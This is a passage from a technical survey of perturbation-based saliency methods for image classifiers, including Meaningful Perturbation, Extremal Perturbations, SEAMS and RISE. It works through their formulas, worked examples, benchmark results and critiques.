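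One photograph shows a plate with chocolate sauce, a jar of the sauce and a spoon. GoogLeNet gave "chocolate sauce" a probability of 0.610, and the mask highlighted the spoon. Blurring a box around the jar lowered the probability to 0.351, while blurring a box around the spoon lowered it to 0.015. A box has none of the mask's fine shape, so this is good evidence that the spoon itself mattered in this photograph. Fong and Vedaldi suggest as an explanation that ImageNet's chocolate-sauce photographs contain more spoons than jars. This seemed true of the photographs they looked at, but they did not report a count, so the explanation is more tentative.

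In an image of a pickup truck, another attribution method, contrastive excitation backprop, highlighted the rear bumper. Blurring a box there raised the pickup probability from 0.717 to 0.850. Blurring a box over the upper half of the truck, which the mask had highlighted, lowered it to 0.018.

Fong and Vedaldi call the spoon, the upper half of the truck and the face of a Pekinese dog "minimally sufficient parts". The deletion game shows only that blurring these parts is enough to suppress the predicted label. Testing whether GoogLeNet would still classify the image as chocolate sauce from the spoon alone requires the preservation game.

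### Simplified masks and minimal boxes

Two larger experiments tested whether the masks' effect depends on their exact values. In the first, Fong and Vedaldi blurred each mask further and made it binary, hiding every pixel whose mask value was below a threshold. They raised the threshold from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 and applied the binary masks to 5,000 ImageNet photographs with all three fills. GoogLeNet's class probability fell quickly as the threshold rose, even with the constant and noise fills, which the search had not used.

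This result counts against the idea that the masks work only through a precise pattern of half-blurred pixels. It is weaker evidence that they mark the right place, because a higher threshold also hides a larger area. Random regions of the same size would also have lowered the score, and the experiment did not include them as a control.

The second experiment did compare locations. For each of several attribution methods, Fong and Vedaldi cut the saliency map at thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, drew the tightest box around what remained, and blurred the photograph inside it. They recorded the smallest box that lowered the score by 80%, 90%, 95% or 99%. Meaningful Perturbation gave the smallest boxes on average at all four levels.

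However, the design suits the method, partly because the blur inside the box is the same fill that the search used. A box also favours maps that consist of one compact blob, because the tightest box around two small marks in opposite corners covers the whole picture. A method that penalises scattered masks therefore has an advantage on this measure, whether or not the classifier's evidence is compact.

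### Eyes and feet

Fong and Vedaldi noticed that in masks for animal photographs, faces seemed to matter more than feet. They tested this on 3,558 images from 76 animal classes in which earlier annotators had marked the eyes and feet. They averaged the mask values in a 5×5-pixel window around each marked point. Since 0 means hidden, a lower average indicates a more important spot. The average was lower around the eyes than around the feet in all 76 classes.

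The difference varied a good deal. For tigers, the average around the feet was 3.82 times the average around the eyes, but for bison it was only 1.07 times. When Fong and Vedaldi grouped the classes, the ratio was 4.03 for small mammals, 3.70 for dogs, 3.03 for birds, 2.53 for large mammals, and 1.96 for amphibians and reptiles.

A consistent result over 76 classes is unlikely to be due to chance, and it suggests that GoogLeNet depends more on heads than on feet. It does not show that eyes in particular matter. The window is smaller than a grid cell, and the smoothing spreads each cell over its neighbours, so the mask cannot distinguish an eye from the rest of a small face. The starting disc may also account for part of the difference, because feet tend to be near the bottom of a photograph, outside the central disc, and so are not hidden when the search starts.

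### Drawing boxes and pointing at objects

Fong and Vedaldi also ran two standard tests that compare a map with human annotation. In the localisation test, a program turns the saliency map into a box around the main object in each of about 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The program can cut the map at a fixed value, at a multiple of the map's average, or at the point where the most salient pixels contain a fixed share of the map's total. A box is correct if its overlap with the annotated box is at least half the area that the two cover together. The other test was the pointing game, on 20,721 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes that often contain several objects.

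| Method | Localisation error, fixed value (%) | Fixed share (%) | Multiple of average (%) | Pointing accuracy, all (%) | Difficult images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful Perturbation | 44.0 | 43.1 | 43.2 | 37.49 | 30.64 |
| Plain occlusion | 51.2 | 49.4 | 48.6 | 44.50 | 36.45 |
| Gradient | 46.0 | 43.9 | 41.7 | 36.40 | 28.21 |
| Excitation backprop | 46.1 | 38.7 | 39.0 | 41.78 | 32.73 |
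| Grad-CAM | 48.1 | 48.0 | 47.5 | 41.10 | 30.59 |
| Centre of the image | – | – | – | 27.93 | 17.86 |

In the table, "gradient" means the size of the gradient at each pixel. Excitation backprop and Grad-CAM trace the class score back through the network's layers. Plain occlusion uses a 35×35 square.

Meaningful Perturbation drew better boxes than plain occlusion under every rule, but it was seven points worse at pointing. A good box has to cover most of the object, whereas even a crude map can succeed at pointing if its peak is on the object.

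The method's localisation figures also come from non-default settings. To cover more of each object, Fong and Vedaldi suppressed the network's top five predictions together, raised λ₁ tenfold to 0.001, and lowered β to 2 for sharper edges. With the default settings and a single class, the error was between 46.0% and 48.4%, lower than for plain occlusion but higher than for the gradient under all three rules.

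They had not expected to do well in either test, because the deletion game looks for the smallest part that matters, or for a misleading cue, and neither has to match the whole object. This is a fair defence, but it also applies to plain occlusion. They tried two variants of occlusion to find the cause of the poor results. The first slid a soft-edged disc, 35 pixels across, over the image and blurred the area under it, scoring 45.41%. The second blurred discs of random size and position, kept the 10% that lowered the classifier's score most, and pointed at the centre of the smallest of these, scoring 42.31%.

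Both variants used blur, and the second also looked for a small region with a large effect, which is the idea behind the deletion game. Fong and Vedaldi conclude that the idea is sound even though their implementation "struggles on this task". If so, the fault must lie in the penalties, the gradient search or the way they picked a point from the map. Mask values cannot go below 0, so several places often tie for most salient. They averaged the locations of tied places, which can put the chosen point on the background between two separate regions.

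Meaningful Perturbation reports that its method did not produce salient heatmaps for very small objects. It attributes this to the penalties on size and roughness, which it says yield well-formed masks only when an object is easy to see. The supplement reports the same weakness on COCO for small or partly hidden objects, except, oddly, for some very small traffic lights.

This can happen with the default weights. Suppose that a small object fills a 3×3 block of cells and has a class probability of 0.05, so hiding it can lower the objective by at most 0.05. A sharp-edged mask over the block adds a penalty of about 0.12, which outweighs that reduction. If the probability falls in proportion to how strongly the mask hides the block, the best mask hides it by about 37%, and the heatmap shows a faint smudge. If the same object had a probability of 0.9, the best mask would hide it completely. The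 strength of a mark therefore depends on the network's confidence as well as the importance of the region. Fong and colleagues later described the 2017 method as not competitive in the pointing game.

### What the restriction takes for granted

Meaningful Perturbation assumes that the evidence for a class lies in a few compact regions. It also assumes that a network's response to a smooth mask shows what the network usually relies on, and that only rough masks produce artefacts in its response.

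The penalties at the default weights illustrate the first assumption. The penalty is about 0.02 for a single 7×7 block with faded edges, 0.078 for hiding the whole picture, and about 0.8 for fully hiding twenty separate cells. If a classifier relies on twenty small marks scattered across a photograph, the way to remove them all with the lowest penalty is to hide most of the picture, at least partly. The resulting map is broad and nearly even, so a reader would conclude that the network uses the general appearance of the scene. The same map would be correct for a network that does use the general appearance.

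Compact evidence can also be too fine for a smooth mask to isolate. Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, argue that such a mask cannot separate a detail that the classifier uses from irrelevant patterns right beside it. Their method, ShearletX, breaks the photograph into edges and textures of different sizes and directions, then masks those components instead of the pixels. In a photograph of a child playing a harp, ShearletX kept the harp's outline and removed the child, whereas a smooth mask over the same area would have to keep or hide both. The network still recognised the harp.

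Kolek and colleagues also provide some support for the second assumption. On 500 ImageNet photographs, they counted the edges that appeared in the masked image but not in the original. Smooth masks created almost none, while masks with no smoothness constraint created many. In one case, the unconstrained mask produced a barn that was not in the photograph. The smooth masks came from the 2019 method, which guarantees a minimum smoothness. The 2017 penalties only discourage roughness, and the maypole photograph shows that masks made with them can still contain sharp shapes.

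A lack of new edges is also only one sign of normal behaviour. In another experiment, Fong and Vedaldi searched for masks on adversarial images, where faint noise had already changed GoogLeNet's label. The masks looked abnormal, and a second network, trained on 4,000 images to tell the heatmaps of clean photographs from those of adversarial ones, was right 93.6% of the time. When Fong and Vedaldi applied the masks to 5,000 adversarial images, the label of the clean photograph returned to first place in 40.64% of cases and was always among the top five, probably because blurring a region removes the fine noise inside it. The restriction keeps fine patterns out of the mask but doesn't affect those in the photograph, so a smooth mask can still highlight a region because of noise that no person would notice.

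## Extremal Perturbations: a fixed area in place of a penalty

The size of the mask that a penalised search returns depends as much on λ, the weight on size, as on the network, and nothing in the photograph determines the correct λ. Suppose the best mask covering 5% of an image preserves a class probability of 0.60, and the best masks covering 10%, 20% and 40% preserve 0.85, 0.95 and 0.97. With a penalty of 0.06 per percentage point of area, the search returns the 5% mask. With a penalty of 0.02 it returns the 10% mask, and with 0.005 it returns the 20% mask.

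Extremal Perturbations, by Fong and colleagues, removes this choice by having the user fix the mask's area first. The search then finds the best mask of that size, and the user can repeat it for other sizes to see how the score changes.

### The smallest sufficient area

Write Φ for the class score and a for the share of the image that the mask keeps. The method finds

m_a = the smooth mask of area a with the highest Φ(masked image)

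a* = the smallest a for which Φ(image masked with m_a) ≥ Φ₀

Fong and colleagues use blur as the fill and take Φ to be the network's score before it is converted into a probability. They set Φ₀ to the score of the unaltered image and try mask areas of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. They search for each mask separately, so the 5% mask need not lie inside the 10% mask. Ablation Paths joins the sizes into one sequence.

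In a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher score than keeping all of it. Blurring the region marked by the 20% mask lowered the score about as much as blurring the whole image. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi give a* for 58 ImageNet photographs in the *Supplementary Materials for “Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks”*. It was 20% for 27 of them, 10% for 17, 5% for three, and 40% or more for the other 11.

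Extremal Perturbations calls these masks extremal because no smaller mask reaches the same score. That holds only for smooth masks at the sizes tried, and only if the gradient search finds the best mask at each size. Scattered pixels might reach the same score with less area.

Fong and colleagues also report that, for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the score never fell as the mask grew towards a*. The test compares only areas below a*, so this result is weaker than it sounds. With the six areas listed above, an image whose a* is 5% or 10% has no pair to compare and passes automatically. This is true of 20 of the 58 examples, and another 27 have only one pair.

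### Sorting the mask values

Gradient search cannot work with a simple count of kept pixels, so the method sorts all the mask values from smallest to largest and compares them with a target list r_a, which has zeros for the share to hide followed by ones for the share to keep:

R_a(m) = Σ (sorted m − r_a)²

For a mask of five values and an area of 40%, the target is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1.

| Mask | Sorted | Average value | R_a |
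|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.20 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

In the first row, the third-smallest value, 0.6, should be 0 and contributes 0.36 of the 0.51. The next step of the search lowers this value most and raises 0.7 and 0.9. The program records each value's original position, so it applies each correction to the right pixel. The second row has exactly the right average but the worst score, because the rule penalizes half-hidden pixels as well as the wrong area. The last two rows score the same because sorting discards position, so which pixels the mask keeps depends on the class score.

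The full search maximises Φ(masked image) − λR_a(m), which reintroduces a weight, λ. Fong and colleagues argue that its value hardly matters because they make it large enough to force the mask to match the requested area almost exactly. In Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation*, the implementation that accompanies the paper, the weight starts at 300 and grows to about 4,900 over 800 steps. The code averages the squared differences, so keeping an extra 1% of the image adds a penalty equal to 3 points of class score at the start and 49 at the end. For comparison, the porcupine's scores fit on a scale from 0 to 35.

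The argument is weaker at the edges of the mask. A smooth mask must take values between 0 and 1 along its outline, so it can never match the target exactly, and a longer outline produces a larger mismatch. Fong and colleagues regard this as a benefit because it encourages compact masks. The area rule therefore also biases the mask's shape, by an amount that depends on λ.

### Building smoothness into the mask

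The 2017 method penalised roughness, so a rough mask could still win if it changed the score enough. Extremal Perturbations generates its masks in a way that cannot produce sharp changes. The search adjusts a coarse grid of values, m̄. Each grid value sets the height of a soft-edged disc, and each pixel takes the value of the tallest disc at that point:

m(u) = the maximum over all grid positions v of k(u − v) × m̄(v)

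Here k is the profile of a disc, which equals 1 at the centre and falls towards 0. Taking the maximum keeps a cell set to 1 at 1, whereas an ordinary blur averages neighbouring values and would leave only a faint patch where one kept cell sits among hidden ones.

The mask also cannot change faster than a single disc does. Between one pixel and its neighbour, the disc that sets the value at the first pixel can fall only as fast as its slope allows, and the other discs can only raise the maximum. The same argument starting from the neighbour limits how fast the mask can rise.

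With a true maximum, each pixel's correction would reach only one grid cell, so the search would adjust slowly. Fong and colleagues therefore use a weighted average that strongly favours the largest value.

With the code's default settings, a 224×224 image has a 32×32 grid of 1,024 values, more than the 784 in Meaningful Perturbation. The wide discs keep the masks simple. One cell set to 1 fully preserves a patch 21 pixels across and preserves a patch about 46 pixels across at half strength or more. The larger patch covers roughly 3% of the image.

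In the supplement's comparison, the 2017 masks consistently formed one connected region, while the new masks could pick out separate objects of the same class. Some of the 2017 masks missed the object entirely or looked speckled. Fong and colleagues made the 2017 masks with GoogLeNet and the new ones with VGG16, so the two sets are not strictly comparable.

### The 2019 pointing game

A nearly binary mask has no single most salient pixel, so for the pointing game Fong and colleagues summed masks of four areas, blurred the sum and used its peak. The areas ranged from 2.5% to 20% for PASCAL VOC07 and from 1.8% to 10% for COCO, where objects are smaller. Each cell in the table gives percentage accuracy on all images, then on the difficult subset. The figures for Extremal Perturbations and RISE are averages of three runs.

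| Method | VGG16, VOC07 | VGG16, COCO | ResNet50, VOC07 | ResNet50, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbations | 88.0 / 76.1 | 51.5 / 45.9 | 88.9 / 78.7 | 56.5 / 51.5 |
| RISE | 86.9 / 75.1 | 50.8 / 45.3 | 86.4 / 78.8 | 54.7 / 50.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 / 74.0 | 54.2 / 49.0 | 90.4 / 82.3 | 57.3 / 52.3 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 79.9 / 66.5 | 49.7 / 44.3 | 90.7 / 82.1 | 58.5 / 53.6 |
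| Gradient | 76.3 / 56.9 | 37.7 / 31.4 | 72.3 / 56.8 | 35.0 / 29.4 |
| Centre of the image | 69.6 / 42.4 | 27.8 / 19.5 | 69.6 / 42.4 | 27.8 / 19.5 |

Extremal Perturbations beat Grad-CAM only on VOC07 with VGG16. On the full image sets, it beat RISE in every column, but by no more than 2.5 points, and leads of that size were not stable between versions of the paper. In the conference version, Fong and colleagues reported 86.3% for Extremal Perturbations and 88.9% for RISE on VOC07 with ResNet50, almost exactly the reverse of the figures above. They had copied the RISE figure from Petsiuk and colleagues, who left out the images that VOC marks as difficult, which may explain part of the change. But the score for Extremal Perturbations also changed by 2.6 points between versions, more than its lead over RISE in any column.

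### The constants that remain

Fong and colleagues state that their design removes all tunable settings from the search. Sagemüller and Verdier object in a footnote that the examples rely on "no fewer than 5 hard-coded number constants". If anything, this is an undercount, since Facebook's code fixes the grid spacing at 7 pixels, the disc radius parameter at 21, the strongest blur at 20 pixels and the number of blur levels at eight. It also fixes the starting weight and its growth rate, the sharpness of the maximum, the number of steps and the step size.

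Some of these constants should matter little. For example, more steps will not change the answer if the search has converged. But the disc size determines which masks are possible, the blur determines how a pixel is hidden, and the list of areas determines which values a* can take. These choices affect every result, so the objection to the claim that no settings remain is correct.

This criticism is less serious for the method itself. A disc width in pixels and an area in per cent both refer to something visible in the image, unlike the old λ, so a reader can judge whether they suit the object. Still, interpretable settings can have large effects, as Bansal and colleagues found with the blur width of the 2017 method. Fong and colleagues did not report how their masks change when the constants do.

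The paper and the code also differ in some values. The paper gives 1,600 steps and a final weight of 1,200, while the code defaults to 800 steps and reaches a final weight of about 4,900. The paper's printed formula for the disc lacks a minus sign, so its discs would grow taller with distance from the centre.

### Masks from a coordinate network

Byra and Skibbe (2025), in *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, replace the grid with a small neural network. It takes a pixel's coordinates and the desired area and outputs the mask value at that pixel. They train a new network for each photograph, which takes about three minutes, and vary the desired area during training.

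The sorted-area rule stays, as does a smoothing filter modelled on the soft discs. However, one continuous function now produces the masks for all areas, whereas Extremal Perturbations runs a separate search for each. As a result, the masks grow more gradually as the area increases. The filter and the function's continuity keep the masks simple, even though the network has more than 260,000 adjustable weights.

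On 752 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, 68% of the average mask lay on the object, compared with 63% for Extremal Perturbations, 58% for Grad-CAM and 36% for RISE. On 2,230 difficult VOC07 images annotated only with boxes, the figure was 44%, compared with 46% for Extremal Perturbations, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Byra and Skibbe found that different starting weights could produce masks of the same photograph that did not overlap. They then searched for more such masks by penalizing overlap with earlier ones. The share of the mask on the object fell from 68% for the first mask to 42% for the second and 30% for the third. In a photograph of a boat, the fifth mask covered the sky and water. An image may therefore have several sufficient regions of a given size, and a single mask shows only one of them.

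### SEAMS: a budget that the search can change

The SEAMS masks of Trędowicz and colleagues, which have no roughness penalty, also do without the sorting step. Instead, a budget α limits each mask's total:

mask value = the smaller of 1 and α × (pixel's raw value ÷ average raw value)

If five pixels have raw values of 6, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, their average is 2. With α at 0.4, their mask values are 1.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 before the cap, which lowers the first to 1. Raising one pixel's raw value raises the average and so lowers the other pixels' mask values. This drives most mask values towards 0 or 1.

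The search adjusts α along with the pixels to minimise the squared difference between the network's outputs on the masked and original images, plus 2α. This brings back the kind of trade-off that Extremal Perturbations was designed to avoid, since a weight other than 2 would produce masks of a different size. On ten photographs, with a class probability as the target, the average budget ranged from 1.0% to 1.7% of the image across four networks.

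Trędowicz and colleagues also tested Extremal Perturbations on two vision transformers, networks that process an image as a set of patches. With 10% of the pixels kept and the rest filled in from their neighbours, the method preserved average class probabilities of only 24% and 26%, compared with 74% and 76% for SEAMS.

Much of this gap may come from the test. On a smaller transformer, keeping a random scatter of 10% of the pixels preserved 52%, because the fill can rebuild much of a picture from evenly spread samples. A solid box in the centre preserved 14%, and SEAMS reached 59%, only seven points above the scatter. The test therefore puts compact masks like those of Extremal Perturbations at a disadvantage even when they mark the right place. When the researchers removed the most salient pixels first, where lower is better, SEAMS averaged 40% and 39%, against 44% and 48%.

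SEAMS masks also depend on the fill. For a photograph of a spaniel, the mask preserved a class probability of 0.93 with a blurred surround but only 0.34 with a grey one. The blurred surround evidently supplied part of the evidence.

### Training the classifier to accept masks

Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, train a mask generator and a classifier together. The classifier trains on both whole images and masked ones, in which noise matched to the image's average and spread fills the hidden regions. Its training data therefore includes these noise-filled regions, unlike the blurred patches that other methods feed to an already trained network.

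They replace the fixed area with a target distribution for the mask values, Beta(0.2, 0.5). Most of its values lie near 0 or 1, and its mean is 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 29%. A penalty measures how far each mask's values depart from this distribution, and total variation still controls smoothness. The area is only loosely constrained, as the ImageNet masks averaged about 50%.

On ImageNet, the classifier scored 68.0% on masked images, compared with 70.2% for an ordinary ResNet-18 on whole images. The drop was larger on CIFAR-100's smaller images, from 75.5% to 67.0%. When Formby and colleagues removed the distribution penalty on CIFAR-100, the masks turned almost uniformly white and the insertion score fell from 61.1% to 27.4%. Removing the smoothness penalty lowered it only to 58.9%.

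Formby and colleagues argue that the masks show what caused a prediction, because the classifier can make that prediction from the masked image alone. Joint training weakens this argument because it lets the generator encode the class in the positions it keeps, a leak described in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. The masks also explain the jointly trained classifier, so they cannot be used to examine a network that is already trained and deployed.

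### When the evidence does not fit

Extremal Perturbations assumes that the evidence fits a region of the chosen area and smoothness. If the evidence covers a smaller area, the mask must still fill the chosen area, and the search adds pixels for whatever slight effect they have on the score. Much of a mask covering 40% of the image may therefore be unnecessary, which is why a* is more informative than any one mask.

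Scattered evidence causes the opposite problem. If a classifier relies on twenty small, widely separated marks, keeping them all with the default discs takes about 65% of the image. A 10% mask has room for only about three and gives the reader no hint of the others. At 80%, the mask can include all twenty, along with most of the background.

The later methods relax parts of this assumption. SEAMS can keep scattered pixels, but it must rely on varied fills and random distortions to exclude artefacts. Formby and colleagues acknowledge that their rules suit distinct objects better than textures or diffuse patterns. In abdominal ultrasound scans, hiding the black border was enough to meet the target for hidden pixels, so the mask often kept the whole central part of the scan.

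## RISE: averaging random masks drawn from a coarse grid

Meaningful Perturbation and its successors search for one good mask per photograph, so they need rules to avoid artefacts. RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) instead hides random parts of the photograph several thousand times, records the class score each time, and gives each pixel the average score of the masks that left it visible. This requires only the classifier's output, whereas the gradient searches need access to the network's internals. Each run returns a score for every class, so the same runs can be used to explain any of them.

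Petsiuk and colleagues illustrate the method with a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet50 also detected a cow. The map for "sheep" highlighted the white animals, and the map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep. They suggest that the training data contained few black sheep. In a photograph of two birds, the network gave "person" a probability of 39%, and the map attributed most of that to the bird on the left.

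### From an average score to a weighted sum of masks

Write f for the class score, M for a random mask of zeros and ones, and M(λ) for its value at pixel λ. RISE defines the saliency of the pixel as the expected score given that the pixel is visible:

S(λ) = E[ f(image · M) | M(λ) = 1 ]

Covert and colleagues call this summary the "mean when included". Written as a sum over every possible mask m, it becomes

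S(λ) = Σ f(image · m) × P(M = m | M(λ) = 1)

A mask that hides the pixel has probability zero under this condition. A mask that keeps it has its ordinary probability divided by the chance that the pixel is visible. Since m(λ) is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, one expression covers both:

S(λ) = Σ f(image · m) × m(λ) × P(M = m) ÷ P(M(λ) = 1)

The whole map is therefore a sum of masks, each weighted by the score it produced. Nobody can run every mask, so RISE draws N of them at random and computes

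S(λ) ≈ Σ f(image · Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(λ) ÷ (N × average mask value)

Four masks over three cells, A, B and C, are enough to show the arithmetic.

| A | B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

With an average mask value of 0.5, the divisor is 2. Cell A gets (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) ÷ 2 = 1.2, B gets 0.5 and C gets 0.45. A's value exceeds 1, the maximum probability, because A happened to be visible in three masks, while the formula divides by the expected two.

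This error shrinks with more masks but does not vanish. Among 8,000 masks, a cell is visible in 4,000 on average, give or take about 45, or roughly 1%. Suppose a classifier returned 0.5 whatever was hidden. The correct map would be flat, but the estimates would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.006. If those values were stretched over the full colour scale, the noise would look like a pattern.

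*GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini et al., 2026) removes this source of noise in a version of RISE for Aurora, a weather-forecasting model. It subtracts the average score from each score and the average mask value from each mask value before multiplying the two, then divides by the variance of the mask values. For cells that are either fully visible or fully hidden, the result is the average score with the cell visible minus the average score with it hidden. If each cell is equally likely to be visible or hidden, this difference is the Banzhaf value, originally a measure of a voter's power in a committee. The original RISE value is then, in expectation, the overall average score plus half of this difference, so with enough masks both versions rank the cells in the same order.

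### Drawing the masks

For a 224×224 photograph, Petsiuk and colleagues generate and use each mask as follows:

1. Draw a 7×7 grid, setting each cell to 1 or 0 with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256×256 pixels by bilinear interpolation, so that values change steadily from the centre of one cell to the centre of the next.
3. Cut out a 224×224 window, offset by a random 0 to 32 pixels in each direction.
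4. Multiply the photograph by this window, run the classifier and record the score.

The RISE paper gives the cell size as 32 pixels, although stretching seven cells over 256 pixels makes each nearly 37 pixels wide. Interpolation leaves most of the photograph partly dimmed. Away from the borders, a pixel goes completely black only if the four nearest cells are all 0, which happens one time in sixteen. Another sixteenth of the pixels keep their full brightness.

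Petsiuk and colleagues start from a coarse grid for two reasons. Hiding each pixel independently could fool the network as an adversarial example does. It would also allow 2 to the power of 50,176 possible masks, and a larger space needs more samples for a good estimate. Interpolating the coarse grid also avoids sharp edges in the masked photograph.

A coarse grid needs fewer masks because hiding a whole cell tends to change the score more than hiding a single pixel, and larger effects are easier to measure. The number of possible masks doesn't directly affect the error in an average, which depends on how many masks are averaged and how much the score varies. RISE can therefore work with a few thousand masks even though a 7×7 grid has about 563 trillion patterns. If the score were a plain sum of equal contributions, the number of masks needed for a map of given clarity would grow in proportion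 to the number of independently masked parts. There are 1,024 times as many pixels as cells, so matching 8,000 coarse masks would then take about 8 million pixel-level ones.

Drawing masks at random also protects against artefacts. If a gradient search found a pattern that fooled the network, it would keep and strengthen that pattern. RISE draws each of its 8,000 masks independently, and even a mask that scored 1 would add at most 0.00025 to the value of any pixel. However, averaging removes only chance effects. If the network responds consistently to dark blotches, that response affects the score of every mask, and drawing more masks will not cancel it.

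### When the evidence covers several cells

Because RISE samples masks at random instead of searching for them, useful masks may be rare. For example, a classifier might give a class a score of 1 when k particular cells are all visible, and 0 otherwise. If we ignore the interpolation and the shift, every cell is either on or off.

When one needed cell is visible, the other k − 1 are all visible with probability 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, which is that cell's saliency. An idle cell doesn't affect the score, so its saliency is the probability that all k needed cells are visible, 2⁻ᵏ. A needed cell's saliency is therefore higher by 2⁻ᵏ.

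| Needed cells (k) | Masks out of 8,000 that keep them all | Saliency of a needed cell | Saliency of an idle cell | How many of those masks show a given idle cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 2,000 ± 32 |
| 6 | 125 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 62 ± 6 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 4 ± 1.4 |

The last column shows why some maps are noisy. Only the masks that keep all the needed cells contribute to the map, so every needed cell appears in all of them. With k at 6, an idle cell appears in about 62 of the 125 contributing masks and is extremely unlikely to score close to a needed one. With k at 10, the map depends on about eight masks. On average, one or two of the 39 idle cells will be visible in at least seven of them and will look almost as important as the needed cells. With k at 13, the expected number of contributing masks is about one.

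Small changes in the score for other reasons add further error. If they varied the score by about 0.05 from mask to mask, each cell's average would be off by about 0.0008, nearly as much as a needed cell's lead at k = 10. The problem is usually less severe in real networks than in this toy model, because they give partial scores to partly visible objects. But the same calculation applies to any class that the network recognises only when most of a large object is in view.

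Keeping more of each photograph would help in that case. If each cell is visible with probability p, the lead of a needed cell is p^(k − 1) × (1 − p). With p at 0.9 and k at 10, about 2,800 of the 8,000 masks keep all the needed cells, and the lead rises from 0.001 to 0.039. Lowering p has the opposite effect. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) runs RISE with 6,000 masks on a 6×6 grid and keeps each cell with probability 0.1. About 600 of those masks show any one cell, but only about six show any particular three together. The resulting map mostly reflects what the network can recognise from very few visible cells.

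### The results of 2018

Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per photograph for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, numbers they chose by trial. On ImageNet, they compared RISE with the sliding square, Grad-CAM, and LIME, which hides random combinations of superpixels and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's scores. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better.

| Method | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
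|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.7267 | 0.0980 | 0.6663 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.6940 | 0.1014 | 0.6167 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.6766 | 0.1087 | 0.6149 |
| Sliding square | 0.1421 | 0.6618 | 0.1158 | 0.5917 |

RISE scored best in every column, but LIME had only 1,000 samples per photograph, an eighth of what RISE used on ResNet50. Deletion scores are also an imperfect measure. Three runs of RISE on ResNet50 differed by only about 0.0005 in deletion score, but each score is an average over the whole validation set, which largely cancels out the noise in individual maps.

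RISE's results in the pointing game were more mixed, though respectable for a method that doesn't use the network's internals. For VGG16, it scored 87.3% on VOC07 and 50.7% on COCO, ahead of contrastive excitation backprop at 80.0% and 49.6%. For ResNet50, it scored 88.9% and 55.6%, behind class activation mapping, which uses the network's last feature maps and scored 90.6% and 58.4%.

Petsiuk and colleagues also published failures, in which the map marked important features but left bright patches scattered over the background. They attribute this noise partly to using only a sample of the masks, and report that it is more common when a photograph contains objects of varying sizes. This fits the toy model, because the same grid is used for a small object that may occupy one cell and a large one that may occupy ten.

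### Irregular cells

Square grid cells are convenient, and *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022), a master's thesis, tests whether their shape matters by replacing them with the cells of a Voronoi mesh. The method scatters seed points at random over the image and assigns every pixel to its nearest seed, which divides the image into irregular polygons. Gaussian blur softens the polygons' edges, and different meshes replace the random shift.

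The table gives results for ResNet50 on 200 ImageNet photographs, with 4,000 masks per photograph and half the cells visible. Sakowicz matched the strength of the blur so that the shapes could be compared. The first figure in each pair is for squares and the second is for polygons.

| Number of cells | Deletion | Insertion | Pointing accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.126 / 0.109 | 0.628 / 0.640 | 71.3 / 75.9 |
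| 25 | 0.110 / 0.101 | 0.643 / 0.653 | 78.9 / 80.7 |
| 49 | 0.099 / 0.096 | 0.658 / 0.662 | 85.4 / 80.7 |
| 81 | 0.093 / 0.090 | 0.661 / 0.667 | 85.9 / 83.5 |

With squares, increasing the number of cells from 16 to 49 improved all three measures more than switching to polygons did at any number of cells. Increasing it again to 81 brought only small gains. Polygons helped most when the cells were large, and they lowered pointing accuracy at 49 cells or more. On all 50,000 validation photographs, with 49 cells, polygons improved ResNet50's deletion score from 0.0988 to 0.0917 and its insertion score from 0.6582 to 0.6659, but pointing accuracy fell from 87.3% to 86.0%.

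The insertion score of 0.6582 is for ordinary square-grid RISE at the 2018 settings, for which Petsiuk and colleagues had reported 0.7267. Sakowicz ruled out reduced numerical precision and errors in the evaluation code but never found the cause. The discrepancy is about nine times the difference between squares and polygons, and the lower score would put RISE below the sliding square's published score. Insertion scores from different papers are evidently unsafe to compare, even for the same method and network.

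Blur mattered more than shape in Sakowicz's search over 2,352 combinations of settings on two photographs. Maps improved with a weaker blur than bilinear interpolation produces, and got worse with no blur. Two photographs are weak evidence for a general rule, but the standard method's blur strength simply follows from the grid size and was not chosen separately.

### Slicing and misattribution

Sakowicz also describes two ways random cells can mislead. One, "feature slicing", occurs when the boundary between two cells cuts through an object. In one demonstration, a hand-built mesh put each of several goldfish in its own cell, and the map ranked the fish by how confidently the network recognised them. Sakowicz then added a seed that split the top-ranked fish between two cells. Its halves were rarely visible together, so its saliency dropped and a different fish became the brightest spot on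 the map.

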